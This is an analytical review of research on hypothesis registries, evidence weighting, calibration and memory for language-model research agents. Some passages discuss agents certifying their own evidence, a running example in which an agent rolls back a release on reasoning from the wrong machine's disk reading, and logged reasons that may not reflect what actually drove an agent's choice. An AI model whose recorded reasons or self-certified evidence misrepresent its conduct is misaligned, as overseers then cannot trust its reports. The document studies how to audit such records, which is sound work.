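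*Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, 2026) describes the most complete hypothesis record so far for a language-model agent. In its Hypothesis Evolution Protocol (HEP), the agent uses seven tools to work with a registry of hypotheses.

Each hypothesis has an identifier, a statement, a testable prediction, a probability, a status and a list of the hypotheses it came from. The registry is an append-only log in which each event includes a fingerprint of the previous one, so later edits can be detected. The registry computes each hypothesis's current probability and status by replaying the log.

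| Tool | What the agent does with it |
|---|---|
| `propose_hypothesis` | Registers a hypothesis, with a prior and a written rationale |
| `attach_evidence` | Adds one piece of evidence and states a new probability, with reasons |
| `transition_hypothesis` | Changes the status |
| `refine_hypothesis` | Creates a revised version; the original keeps its own status |
| `merge_hypotheses` | Combines hypotheses about the same question |
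| `list_hypotheses` | Looks up the competing hypotheses, with their probabilities and statuses |
| `get_hypothesis` | Reads the full history of one hypothesis |

Each hypothesis is marked as proposed, under test, supported, refuted or dormant. The agent marks a hypothesis as dormant, and records why, when it can't test the hypothesis further or a newer one has absorbed it. It can create a hypothesis from scratch, base one loosely on another, refine an existing one, or merge existing ones. It can refine or merge only hypotheses that already have a verdict or at least one piece of evidence, which prevents it from piling untested ideas on top of each other.

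When evidence comes from a computation or an analysis, the agent has to certify that the method was adequate and the result valid. Otherwise, the registry stores the evidence but marks it insufficient and leaves the hypothesis's probability unchanged. The registry accepts a verdict of "supported" only at a probability of 0.8 or more, and "refuted" only at 0.2 or less.

### The log of a refuted hypothesis

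Hypothesis `hyp_31a58d` entered the registry with a probability of 0.35. The agent later attached a piece of evidence against it, certified the evidence and lowered the probability to 0.16. Since 0.16 is below 0.2, the registry accepted the verdict "refuted". The log still holds the proposal, the evidence, the new probability and the verdict, so a reader can see that the agent once gave the hypothesis about a one-in-three chance.

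The log doesn't record how strong the agent took the evidence to be, but this can be calculated with Bayes' rule. The agent's odds on the hypothesis fell from 35 to 65 to 16 to 84, so it treated the evidence as about 2.8 times as likely if the hypothesis was false as if it was true. If the agent had started at 0.5, the same evidence would have lowered its probability only to 0.26, and the registry would not have accepted the verdict. The verdict therefore depended on the prior, which the agent chose, as well as on the test.

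Another example shows how links between hypotheses record what the agent tried after a refutation. In a study of why two kinds of metal atom form regular patterns in some crystals, the agent proposed a textbook explanation based on their electronic structure, with a confidence of 0.50. Tests lowered this to 0.14. The agent proposed a refined version at 0.58, then refuted that too, at 0.18. It then turned to a different metal in the crystal, which led to an exception in its final rule. Without the two refuted entries, a later agent might well try the textbook explanation again.

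### What the trials measured

Takahara and Mizoguchi gave an agent based on GPT-5.5 three questions, each about a family of crystals: dioxides, double perovskites (crystals with two kinds of metal atom that can form patterns), and simple compounds of a metal with one other element. The agent had to find which structure a particular machine-learning model of atomic forces predicts to be most stable for each compound, and explain the pattern within each family. The answers weren't in any textbook, because they concerned that model's behaviour rather than real crystals.

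The agent produced between 10 and 20 hypotheses per task, used all four ways of creating them, and left none open. In the dioxide run, it merged four of its sixteen hypotheses into a candidate rule and developed that into a ranked list of chemical effects. Across the tasks, its final rules had probabilities of 0.97, 0.96 and 0.90. Takahara and Mizoguchi report that the agent verified each one by predicting structures for compounds it had not examined when it formed the rule.

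They then compared HEP with an agent that planned, executed and replanned, using the same model and computing tools, with three runs for each. They classified every step as proposing, testing, collecting evidence, updating a belief, judging or revising a hypothesis. Tests made up 83% of the planning agent's steps, and it never updated a belief. When the agent using HEP recorded evidence, it then updated a belief 78% of the time.

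This comparison partly measures how often the HEP agent used a tool that the planning agent lacked. Every call to `attach_evidence` that changed the probability counted as a belief update, whereas the planning agent had to state an update in free text and GPT-5.5 had to recognise it. The HEP agent also had a prompt about handling hypotheses with discipline, and Takahara and Mizoguchi acknowledge that a prompt about beliefs might have drawn updates out of the planning agent as well. The comparison shows that the HEP agent used the registry as intended and that planning alone didn't produce a readable history of beliefs. It scored only the kinds of step each agent took, so it doesn't show that the planning agent reasoned worse or gave worse answers.

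Weaker models used the protocol less fully on the dioxide task, again with three runs each:

| | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypotheses per run | 14.7 | 6.7 | 4.0 |
| Longest line of descent, in generations | 4.7 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| Share of hypotheses created from scratch | 25% | 53% | 62% |

GPT-5.4-mini left 36% of its hypotheses open. In one run, GPT-4.1 proposed three hypotheses and ran computations but never attached a result to any of them. Ríos-García and colleagues found the same failure in agents without a registry. Evidently, giving a model a field for evidence doesn't ensure that the model fills it in, though GPT-5.5 did so reliably enough to close every hypothesis.

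### How much do HEP's probabilities mean?

In HEP, the agent states its probabilities without a program to compute them, and it certifies its own evidence. In the data job, the agent would probably have certified the disk reading, because it believed it was on the right machine. Takahara and Mizoguchi suggest replacing the agent's certificate with automatic checks where possible, or with a separate agent that audits the evidence.

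In all three tasks, every hypothesis with a prior above 0.7 ended as supported. Takahara and Mizoguchi suggest that the agent may have given high priors only to hypotheses that deserved them, or that it may not have tested its favourites severely enough. If an agent with well-judged probabilities gives ten independent hypotheses 0.8 each, about two should turn out false, and all ten will be true only 11% of the time. A perfect record could therefore be a warning sign, although many of these hypotheses shared parents and evidence and so weren't independent.

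Merged hypotheses had an average prior of 0.81, which is already above the threshold for "supported", so a merged hypothesis could pass without a new test. No minimum number of tests appears in the published rules. H3 could have passed the same way, since the agent put it at 0.9 without opening any files.

The high priors for mergers are also odd, because a hypothesis that asserts four things at once can't be more probable than the least probable of them. Four independent claims at 0.9 each have a joint probability of 0.66. The agent may have worded its merged rules more cautiously than their parents, or evidence may have supported the combination directly. But the registry doesn't check whether a merger's high prior is justified, and it has no described rule that the probabilities of competing explanations should add up to one.

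Stated probabilities also make it harder to withdraw evidence. None of the seven tools removes evidence from a hypothesis. An agent that learned the disk reading came from the wrong machine could attach that discovery as new evidence and state a new probability, and the old entries would stay readable. But a program couldn't replay the log without that reading to recompute the probability, because the log holds the agent's probability after each piece of evidence instead of the likelihoods. Asking the agent for likelihoods before each test would fix this if it can estimate them well.

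### Computing the strength of the evidence: POPPER

*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes POPPER, a system that tests hypotheses without asking the model how strong its evidence is. One such hypothesis is "the gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2" (a protein of the immune system). One agent proposes a consequence of the hypothesis that existing data could contradict or confirm, and another writes and runs the analysis.

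The analysis produces a p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no relationship. The claim that there is none is called the null hypothesis. POPPER converts the p-value *p* into an e-value,

*e* = κ · *p*^(κ − 1), with κ between 0 and 1,

and multiplies the e-values from successive tests. If the product reaches 1/α, where α is the error rate that the user will accept, POPPER rejects the null hypothesis and declares the original hypothesis validated. For α = 0.1 the product has to reach 10.

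The ZAP70 example fits κ = 0.5:

| Round | What the agent tested | p-value | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Physical contact between the gene's protein and related proteins | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | Whether the gene is active in the same tissues as related genes | 0.0088 | 2.67 |
| 3 | Genetic variants that change the gene's activity | None; the test failed | Not given |
| 4 | Rare variants of the gene and immune traits | 0.00047 | 30.78 |

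The first test found nothing and halved the product. The second multiplied it by 5.3 and the fourth by 23. The three completed tests alone would give a product of about 61, so POPPER seems to have counted the failed test as another factor of 0.5. The product exceeds 10 with or without that factor.

The method works like a bet at fair odds. If the null hypothesis is true, each e-value averages at most 1, so nobody can expect to make money by betting against it, no matter when they stop. A player who starts a fair game with one dollar has at most a one-in-ten chance of ever holding ten dollars. *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (2026) attributes this bound to Ville's inequality. The method suits agents because they usually decide whether to run another test after seeing the last result, which would invalidate many ordinary statistical methods.

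The guarantee holds only if each test is a real consequence of the hypothesis and the agent chooses it without having seen the data. A language model can break both conditions, so POPPER shows the designing agent only the names and descriptions of the data tables, and a separate model call rejects irrelevant tests. To measure false positives, Huang and colleagues scrambled the data so that no relationship remained. With α at 0.1, POPPER validated 10.3%, 8.2% and 8.5% of the false hypotheses on three benchmarks. Without the relevance check, the rate on the interleukin-2 benchmark rose from 8.2% to 34%. With the small model Claude 3.5 Haiku, it reached 78%, although the formula was the same.

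One variant had the model estimate the likelihood ratio, or how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. This is close to asking the agent in the data job for its 0.05 and 0.6. The variant's false-positive rates on the three benchmarks were 15.2%, 1.6% and 18.0%, so it exceeded the limit on two and was stricter than necessary on the other. The main experiments used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, and newer models may estimate better. Still, the result is a reason to test a model's likelihood estimates before basing a record on them.

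POPPER's product isn't the probability that the hypothesis is true. Suppose an agent tests 100 hypotheses, ten of them true, and validates 60% of the true ones and 10% of the false ones. It then has six true findings and nine false ones. Its false discovery rate, the share of reported findings that are false, is 9 in 15, or 60%, even though every test met its error limit.

*Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) describes a system that controls this rate across a stream of hypotheses. It also warns that model-written code may accidentally train on the data meant for the final check, producing low p-values that no later correction can repair. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) distinguishes its aim from that of POPPER, which splits one hypothesis into several tests. An agent that registers sixteen hypotheses in a run needs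 to control the rate across all of them, and a record that includes the failed ones shows how many it tried.

POPPER suits questions that a statistical test can address, but a successful login in the data job has no obvious p-value. Bayes' rule can use any observation for which someone is willing to state likelihoods.

### Turning repeated answers into a probability: AutoDiscovery

*AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that explores a dataset without a set question. The system measures the model's belief in a hypothesis as a probability, computed from many short answers by the model, and uses changes in that belief to decide what to investigate next. Arbor, which also grows a tree of hypotheses, chooses by task scores instead.

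AutoDiscovery asks the model *n* times whether a hypothesis is true (*n* = 30 for GPT-4o) and counts the "true" answers, *k*. It represents the model's belief as a Beta distribution, a curve over all probabilities from 0 to 1, with parameters 1 + *k* and 1 + *n* − *k*. After the experiment, it shows the model the results, asks the question another 30 times and adds the new counts to the old.

For example, if the model answers "true" 24 times before the experiment and 3 times after it, the average belief falls from 25/32 (0.78) to 28/62 (0.45). The system counts this result as a surprise because the average crossed 0.5. The original version measured the size of the surprise with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to quantify how far one distribution is from another. A February 2026 update uses the change in the average instead.

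The searches covered 21 datasets, with 500 hypotheses for each. People with master's degrees or doctorates in technical fields rated a sample of the findings. Findings identified as surprising by comparing the model's beliefs before and after it saw the evidence also surprised these raters 67% of the time, compared with 11% when the model was asked directly whether a finding was surprising.

Agarwal and colleagues also compared a stated probability with a computed one. GPT-4o gave "Health is a strong predictor of lifespan" a prior of 0.96. After they showed it 25 facts in favour and 25 against, its stated belief dropped to 0.51, as though it had no prior, while their formula gave 0.74. They conclude that the harness has to combine the prior and the evidence explicitly.

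The 0.74 may not be right either. If the 50 facts were equally likely whether the hypothesis was true or false, Bayes' rule would leave the probability at 0.96. The formula gives 0.74, roughly the average of 0.96 and 0.51, because it weights the 30 answers before the evidence and the 30 after it equally. But 30 answers from one model aren't 30 observations of the world, and asking the model more times after the experiment would change the result without any new evidence. The 2026 update lets researchers set the weight of the evidence, which makes the choice visible but doesn't determine the correct weight. If a model already takes its prior into account when it reads the evidence, as the reasoning models tested by Filbry and colleagues could, the formula would count the prior twice.

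The update addresses a further problem with sampling. A model with moderate confidence, say 0.75, may answer "true" nearly every time, so the count overstates its belief. The new version has five possible answers, from "definitely false" to "definitely true", plus "cannot comment". Abstentions leave the distribution wide, while strong but conflicting evidence makes it narrow around 0.5. HEP's single probability would be 0.5 in both cases, though an agent should look for evidence if it has none and find out why its evidence conflicts if it does.

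### What calibration would require

A set of probabilities is calibrated if the claims given a probability of *p* are true in a fraction *p* of cases. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) writes this as

Pr(*Y* = 1 | *c* = *p*) = *p*,

where *c* is the stated confidence and *Y* is 1 if the claim is correct and 0 if not. The usual measure, the expected calibration error, sorts claims into groups of similar confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, giving larger groups more weight.

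Calibration alone doesn't make an agent's confidence useful. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) compares an agent that gives every piece of code 70% with one that gives correct code 95% and incorrect code 30%. If 70% of the code is correct, the first agent has a calibration error of zero, but its answers don't help anyone find the faulty code. The second has an error of 0.125 and is far more useful. The second agent also has the better Brier score, 0.03 compared with 0.21, where lower is better. This score is the average of (*c* − *Y*)², where *c* is the agent's confidence and *Y* is 1 if the code is correct and 0 if it isn't.

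Models' stated confidence is often too high. In *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026), it averaged 87%, while 83% of answers were correct, with a calibration error of 0.139. The share of checked claims that passed an external verifier was better calibrated, with an error of 0.093. Asking the models for their confidence together with the answer raised stated confidence to 91% without improving calibration.

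Applying these measures to a hypothesis record requires an independent source of truth. The record's own verdicts are not independent, because HEP marks a hypothesis as supported only if the agent has given it a probability of 0.8 or higher. Checking the probabilities against those verdicts would make any agent look good. For the data job, the source could be an engineer's diagnosis the next morning. For the crystal questions, someone could calculate the preferred structures of many more compounds and see how often each rule predicts them correctly. The check should include dormant hypotheses where possible, since the agent may have shelved the ones that were hardest to judge.

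Checking whether "0.9" means nine times out of ten also takes many hypotheses. If 20 independent hypotheses each have a 0.9 probability of being true, the share that turns out true has a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. With 100 hypotheses, it is still 3. One HEP run produces only about fifteen hypotheses across all probability levels, and many of them share parents. The check would therefore take dozens of runs on different questions, with the same model and prompts, because changing either could change how often hypotheses given 0.9 turn out true.

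## Does keeping a structured record make an agent work better?

In experiments, agents with structured records have usually done better than agents without them, but few of the experiments separate the effect of the record from the effects of other changes made with it. Well-calibrated probabilities in a record don't show that it improves the agent's work, because the agent can write them down and then ignore them. A record could help by letting the agent look up what it has already tried, or by making it state and test a belief before relying on it. It could also hurt if the agent sticks to something it wrote earlier that was wrong.

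### Remembering what was tried

*Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (Jin, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes Arbor, a system that improves research software through repeated experiments. Arbor starts with code, a goal such as reaching a target accuracy in fewer training steps, and two sets of test material. The agent can use the development set any number of times, while the held-out set is for checking whether an improvement is real.

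Arbor's record is a tree, and each node has three fields:

- **Hypothesis:** a testable claim about how a change to the code would improve the score. Claims near the root are broad, and those at the ends of branches are specific enough to try.
- **Insight:** a short interpretation of the results, including why they support or weaken the hypothesis.
- **Metadata:** the status, the development score, the factual result and a pointer to the version of the code that the agent tested.

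A long-running coordinator manages the tree and leaves the coding to short-lived agents called executors. In each cycle, it reads the tree, adds new hypotheses under one node and gives the most promising ones to executors. Each executor tests one hypothesis in its own copy of the code. It can repair its code but can't change its hypothesis, because the score would then be evidence about a different claim. The coordinator writes the result into the node and revises the insights on the path up to the root, so that later experiments on other branches can use them. It drops branches that the results have refuted, and it accepts new code only if it beats the current version on the held-out set. After a compaction, the coordinator rereads the tree instead of relying on the summary.

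In one run, Arbor had to improve a program that answers difficult questions by searching the web. The coordinator first hypothesized that the program accepted answers that matched the obvious clues but not the details. Stricter checking raised the development score, but later experiments showed that checking seldom helped when the search had not found the right answer. The coordinator recorded this as an insight and turned to widening the search. The final design pools candidate answers and evidence from several independent searches.

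Jin and colleagues gave Arbor and two coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, 48 hours for each of six tasks. Arbor and Claude Code both used Claude Opus 4.6, while Codex used GPT-5.5, so the comparison between Arbor and Claude Code is fairer. In the last two tasks, the agents improved programs that generate practice problems. These tasks were scored by how much more often a strong model solves the problems when it gets several attempts instead of one.

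| Task and held-out measure | Start | Codex | Claude Code | Arbor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training method: steps needed (lower is better) | 3,325 | 3,325 | 3,287.5 | 3,237.5 |
| Model architecture: final loss (lower is better) | 1.098 | 1.083 | 1.033 | 1.028 |
| Agent for terminal tasks: tasks passed | 69.8% | 73.6% | 71.7% | 77.4% |
| Web-search agent: correct answers | 45.3% | 50.0% | 53.3% | 67.7% |
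| Search problems: gain from extra attempts | 5.0 | 9.0 | 12.0 | 18.0 |
| Mathematics problems: gain from extra attempts | 1.0 | 6.3 | 8.3 | 20.8 |

Arbor did best on all six, and its average relative gain was more than 2.5 times that of either rival. It used 20 to 43 million tokens per task. Jin and colleagues describe this as comparable to the other agents, so token use probably doesn't explain the difference.

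Some of the leads are small, though. Arbor solved only two more of the 53 terminal tasks than Codex. Arbor also chose between versions of its code using the same held-out evaluator that produced the reported scores. If it chose among ten equally good versions, luck alone could inflate the best score by up to about 9 points on the 53 terminal tasks and up to about 4 points on the 300 web-search questions. That could account for the whole lead on the terminal tasks but not for the 14-point lead over Claude Code in web search. Jin and colleagues also ran the finished search program on two benchmarks that Arbor had never used. Its accuracy rose from 25.5% to 31.5% on one and from 61% to 69% on the other, although the margins of error on the second overlap.

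These comparisons can't show how much the tree contributed, because Arbor also differs from Claude Code in its coordinator, separate executors and held-out check. Jin and colleagues therefore removed parts of Arbor and tested it on MLE-Bench Lite, a set of 22 machine-learning competitions in which good entries earn medals. All three versions used Claude Opus 4.6.

| Version of Arbor | Any medal | Gold medal |
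|---|---|---|
| Complete | 81.8% | 50.0% |
| A flat list of experiments instead of a tree | 63.6% | 31.8% |
| The tree, but no lessons passed upward | 54.5% | 36.4% |

Every version always submitted a valid entry, so the differences are in the quality of the entries. Performance fell by 18 points without the tree and by 27 when lessons weren't passed on. These losses can't be added to give the record's total contribution, because the tree and the lessons depend on each other. A flat list with lessons did better than a tree without them, which suggests that an agent benefits more from drawing conclusions from its experiments than from organizing them.

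The evidence for that ranking is weak. The percentages correspond to medals in 18, 14 and 12 competitions, apparently from one run of each version, and neither drop is statistically significant if the results are treated as independent samples. The flat list still recorded hypotheses and results, so no version shows how Arbor would perform without a record. Jin and colleagues also did not test Arbor without the held-out check or the separate executors. The results therefore don't show how much of Arbor's lead over Claude Code comes from the record.

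Arbor's lead is also smaller against other systems built for machine-learning research. AIBuildAI, which used the same Claude model, won medals in 77.3% of cases. With Gemini 3 Flash, Arbor only tied with AI-Scientist. When both used GPT-5.5, Arbor led Codex by 86.4% to 68.2%.

A memory of past attempts seems to help least when the agent needs an entirely new approach. In the architecture task, Arbor's tree grew to 150 nodes, of which 15 improved the development score and 9 led to accepted changes. The agent eventually recognised that adjusting one setting at a time was no longer helping, but nothing in the tree led it to the larger change it needed.

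### Testing a lesson before storing it

Arbor requires new code to pass a held-out test but adds insights to its tree without one. *When Should Agents Remember?* (Tang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests the lessons themselves. After each task, the system proposes up to three lessons, each with four fields: the situation in which the lesson applies, the change in behaviour, the expected effect, and a program that can check the outcome. For example, one lesson applies when a customer asks for a return flight and gives both dates. The agent should select the round-trip option before searching, fill in both dates, and check that both flights are present before booking. The expected effect is a booking record with a valid flight in each direction.

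The system applies the lesson temporarily and compares the agent's results with and without it on 40 tasks:

- On 8 tasks where the lesson should help, the average score must rise by at least 3 points.
- On 16 tasks chosen to refute it, such as ones that look similar but fall outside its conditions, the failure rate must be no more than 5%.
- On 16 tasks that the agent can already solve, the average loss must be no more than 1 point.

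If a lesson is useful but fails in one identifiable kind of situation, the system narrows the conditions under which the lesson applies and tests it once more, then discards it if it still fails. In one run, the system stored 104 of 380 proposed lessons. It rejected another 101 that had helped enough on the first kind of task but failed on 23% of the tasks chosen to refute them. An agent that kept every lesson that seemed to help would have stored these 101 along with the 104 sound ones.

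Tang and colleagues then changed one part of the system at a time. The table shows success on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on realistic websites, and the share of stored lessons that later made the agent worse on tasks set aside to test this.

| Version | WebArena tasks solved | Stored lessons that did harm |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 39.8% | 3.6% |
| No tasks chosen to refute the lesson | 37.4% | 10.6% |
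| No check on tasks already solved | 38.2% | 8.1% |
| A language model's judgment instead of checking programs | 36.7% | 9.4% |
| Free text instead of the four fields | 35.6% | 11.3% |

Trying to refute the lessons added only 2.4 points to the success rate but cut the share of harmful lessons by about two-thirds. That reduction may matter more for an agent that keeps its memory for months, since bad lessons accumulate. Writing lessons as free text caused the largest loss. This is some of the most direct evidence that structure helps, though part of the loss may come from weaker testing. When a lesson doesn't state the conditions where it applies, the system has little basis for choosing test tasks just outside them.

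On WebArena, replacing the checking programs with a language-model judge hurt performance slightly more than dropping the attempts at refutation altogether. This is relevant to the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol (HEP), in which the agent certifies its own evidence. Requiring an agent to test its beliefs probably helps much less if the agent also decides whether they passed.

The complete system also did better than ACE, which keeps a growing playbook of lessons without such tests. Using the same model, DeepSeek-V3.1, ACE solved at most 26.4% of the WebArena tasks. DeepSeek-V3.1 dates from 2025, and newer models may write better lessons to begin with. The complete system also needs dozens of similar tasks with automatic checks. A booking site can provide these, but an agent repairing a failed data job can't get sixteen similar failures to test H3, its belief that the file format changed.

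An agent can at least examine its reasoning about such beliefs before acting on it. *Verify Before You Commit* (Yuan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes SAVER, a system that checks each line of reasoning for six faults, including missing assumptions, circular arguments and unjustified inferences. It repairs only the faulty steps and checks again before the agent acts on the conclusion or stores it. On questions that require combining several sources, a small Llama model with SAVER answered 43.7% correctly, compared with 38.3% for ordinary step-by-step reasoning and 43.1% for a debate between several copies of a model. SAVER thus did better than ordinary reasoning, but hardly better than a debate without its structured list of faults. The questions were also short, so the result is only weak evidence about agents that work for hours.

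### Showing an agent a record of beliefs

*Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested a belief record by either hiding it from the agents or showing it to them. Nine agents, all using the same DeepSeek model, played Werewolf. Three were secretly werewolves, who kill a player each night, and the other six had to identify the werewolves and vote them out.

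For each agent, a program kept the probability that every other player had each role. It updated the probabilities after events such as claims, votes and deaths, using the formula

logit(*b*_new) = logit(*b*_old) + *w* · *d* · *c*,

where *b* is the probability that a player has a given role and logit(*b*) is the logarithm of its odds, ln(*b*/(1 − *b*)). The weight *w* depends on the kind of event, *d* on whether the event counts for or against the role, and *c* on how credible the agent should find the source. A claim by a player already under suspicion therefore changes the probabilities less. Gao and colleagues set these values by hand, and they don't claim that the results are exact Bayesian probabilities.

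The good side won 20.5% of 200 games with the record hidden, and 39.0% of 200 games with the same random seeds and a summary of the record in each agent's context. In 58 of the matched pairs, the good side won only with the record visible, and in 21 it won only with the record hidden. It won between 30.0% and 41.2% of games in four smaller sets with varied settings, in which both sides saw a record, so the improvement probably isn't a fluke of one set.

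Some of the improvement may have come from greater caution. The witch, a player on the good side, can poison one player per game. With the record hidden, witches used the poison in 29 games and poisoned a player on their own side in 22 of them. With it visible, they used the poison in 11 games and poisoned a player on their own side in 4. They poisoned a werewolf seven times in each set.

Two further results make it doubtful that the agents won more because they had better beliefs. The good side won 25.3% of games when only it saw the record, but 31.3% when only the werewolves saw it. Werewolves already know who their partners are, so they learn little from a list of suspected werewolves, and it may distract them. Also, when both sides saw the record, agents chose its top suspect only about 21% of the time. Gao and colleagues point out that a record could influence an agent in other ways,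 such as by narrowing its choices, and they leave the cause open.

The agents in the comparison games may also have been at a disadvantage, because their instructions still included the parts designed for using beliefs, even though the beliefs had been removed. A version with shuffled probabilities would show whether the record's content mattered or just its presence, but Gao and colleagues left that for later work.

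When agents were told more firmly to follow the record, their agreement with its top suspect rose only from 25% to 28%. The good side's win rate fell from 41.2% to 36.2%, a difference within the margin of error for 80 games per version. The record often had no clear top suspect, and an agent gains little by following a suspicion barely stronger than the next one. In games where only the good side saw the record, the top suspect was a werewolf 49% of the time, compared with about 37.5% for a random guess.

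The study doesn't test whether an agent reasons better when it has to write down its own beliefs, because a program computed the probabilities. The comparison of HEP with a planning agent doesn't show this either.

### Seeing one's own earlier answers

A record can also expose an agent to its earlier mistakes. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind in Large Language Models*, Kumaran and colleagues (2025) asked models a two-choice question, gave them advice from another model and let them answer again. Models changed their minds less often when they could see their first answer than when it was hidden. They also gave contradictory advice more weight than Bayes' rule would prescribe. Hiding the old answer therefore removes one bias but may leave an agent too easily swayed by new evidence.

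*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha et al., 2025) tested how errors in a model's history affect its later steps. The researchers gave models a simple operation to repeat many times, along with the plan and the facts it required, and planted wrong results in the history. The more errors the history contained, the more often the models got later steps wrong. This happened with larger models too, but models that reasoned before answering largely avoided it.

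Both studies used models available in 2025, so it is uncertain how large these effects are in 2026 models. The continuation experiment by Ríos-García and colleagues, which included Claude Sonnet 4.5, is the closer of the two to real agent work. Agents that inherited most of a failed run rarely recovered on tasks where they had to work out something hidden. But they inherited both a conclusion and a history full of errors, so the experiment can't separate the effect of attachment to the conclusion from the effect of the errors.

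If an agent tends to favor a conclusion it has already reached, the harness can leave that conclusion out when prompting the agent to reconsider. If errors in the history cause more errors, the harness also has to keep the faulty steps out of the context. It can do both without deleting anything from the record, so people can still read the superseded entries.

In the data job, the harness could respond to the news about the wrong machine by making a fresh call to the model. The call would include the three hypotheses, their priors, the successful login and the fact that nobody has read the right disk. It would leave out the 0.9 for H3 and the decision to roll back the release. The harness could then compare the new judgment with the recorded one and request another test if they differ. The agent would still need to learn about the rollback before acting, since the old release is now installed.

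But hiding every old conclusion would be a mistake. Arbor did much worse on MLE-Bench Lite when its coordinator could no longer pass lessons, which are a kind of conclusion, up the tree. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Memory in Language Agents*, tested two models on 3,075 questions and also found that saved memory and evidence recovered from the original history each added something the other lacked. Most of these researchers work for MemTensor, which builds memory for agents, so they have an interest in finding saved memory valuable.

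A reasonable compromise is to let the agent use its old conclusions when choosing what to do next, but to give it the evidence without the earlier verdict when it has to decide whether a conclusion still holds. In a related approach, the search agents in Arbor's final web-search design shared candidate answers and the evidence for them but not their plans, because a shared way of breaking down the question had made their searches less independent. None of the studies described here tested the compromise itself.

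### Why the harness seemed to matter so little

Ríos-García and colleagues found that the harness accounted for only 1.5% of the explained variation in success, but neither of their harnesses kept a record of hypotheses, so this finding doesn't necessarily conflict with Arbor's large gains.

A harness can also be useful even if it accounts for a small share of the variation in scores. Suppose three models solve 20%, 50% and 80% of a set of tasks, and a better harness adds 10 points to each. The differences between models produce a variance of 600. The average scores with the two harnesses are each 5 points from the overall mean, which adds a variance of 25. The harness accounts for only 4% of the total, although it raises the weakest model's success rate by half. Jin and colleagues used the same model when they compared Arbor with Claude Code, so differences between models couldn't make the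 effect of the harness look small.

Averaging over several models can hide a benefit too, because some models make better use of a record than others. Lin and colleagues distinguish the value that a record could provide from the value that a particular agent gets from it:

V\*(*M*) = R\*(∅) − R\*(*M*) and V_π(*M*) = R(π, ∅) − R(π, *M*).

Here *M* is the memory and ∅ is an empty one. R\* is the expected loss, or average penalty for mistakes, of the best possible agent using the memory, and R(π, ·) is the expected loss of a particular agent π. In one example, an agent has to decide whether two projects are ready and whether it can release them together. The memory shows only whether the first project is finished. The best possible agent would use this to reduce its expected loss from 3/8 to 1/4. An agent that falls back on a default plan whenever any information is missing would stay at 3/8,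 gaining nothing from the useful information in the memory.

The two studies also tested different kinds of work. Arbor's agents received a score after every experiment, so a wrong explanation of why a change had worked might waste time but couldn't make bad code look good for long. Jin and colleagues measured the quality of the resulting software, not whether the insights in the tree were true. The agents studied by Ríos-García and colleagues had no running score when they had to identify a compound from its spectra, so they couldn't use one to detect a wrong belief before submitting it. The data job falls between these two cases, because the agent finds out whether the job runs but not necessarily why.

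## Are the recorded reasons the real ones?

The reasons an agent records in its decision log often influence its next action, but they can leave out something else that changed its choice. In the data job, the agent wrote that it rolled back the release because H3 (a changed file format) was the only possible cause left. If it would have rolled it back anyway, correcting its belief about H3 won't stop it from doing the same tomorrow.

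### Plausible, supported and faithful reasons

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. They argue that confusing the two is dangerous because an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case.

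Some researchers also use "faithful" to mean that the evidence supports a reason, which is a separate matter from whether the reason produced the answer. Yuan and colleagues, whose SAVER system checks an agent's reasoning before it acts, call a step unfaithful if the information available at that point doesn't support it well enough. In their example, an agent correctly names the book series *Animorphs*, but only because it associated a phrase in the question with one of the books. That step lacks support, but it may well have produced the answer, which would make it faithful in the causal sense.

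The agent's reason for the rollback is plausible, because eliminating alternatives is a sensible way to find a cause. The evidence doesn't support it, because the disk reading came from the wrong machine. We don't know whether the reason is faithful. The agent may have reasoned from the elimination, or it may have relied on a note in its context that a rollback fixed the job last month, in which case it would have done the same whatever the disk reading was.

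A reader can judge from the entry whether a recorded reason is plausible and check whether the event log supports it, but neither check shows whether the reason led to the choice. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a review of how researchers score medical models, points out that a model's stated reasoning can be complete and correct without having caused its answer. Checklists assess only what the model wrote, so the review recommends experiments to test faithfulness, meaning whether the stated reasoning caused the answer.

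### Changing a reason to see whether it matters

To test whether a reason produced a choice, someone has to change the reason and see whether the choice changes. For the rollback, an engineer could restore the agent's context from 02:40, replace the disk reading of 40% with 97%, and run the model again. Because a model's output can vary between runs, the engineer might run it 20 times with each reading. If the agent rolled back the release in 18 runs with the original reading and 17 with the altered one, the reading had little effect on the choice. If the counts were 18 and 2, it had a large effect.

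To test whether the agent's written reasoning affects its action, the engineer could instead leave the evidence alone and change the reasoning, for example so that it concludes that the disk is full. The two tests can give different results. Suppose the note about last month's rollback leads the model to write an argument for H3, and the argument then leads to the rollback. Changing the argument would change the action, but nobody reading the argument would learn about the note.

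The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers can't observe a model's decision process directly. Each test of faithfulness is a proxy with its own assumptions, and the conclusions can vary between tasks and models.

### The PolyGraph audit

Choudhary (2026), in *Keep Your Receipts*, tested the kind of links that truth maintenance relies on. Claude Sonnet read 300 cancer research abstracts, including 61 from papers that had since been retracted, and built a knowledge graph, a store of facts and the relations between them. The model also decided which names referred to the same thing, creating a "merge" for each match, and wrote summaries of related items.

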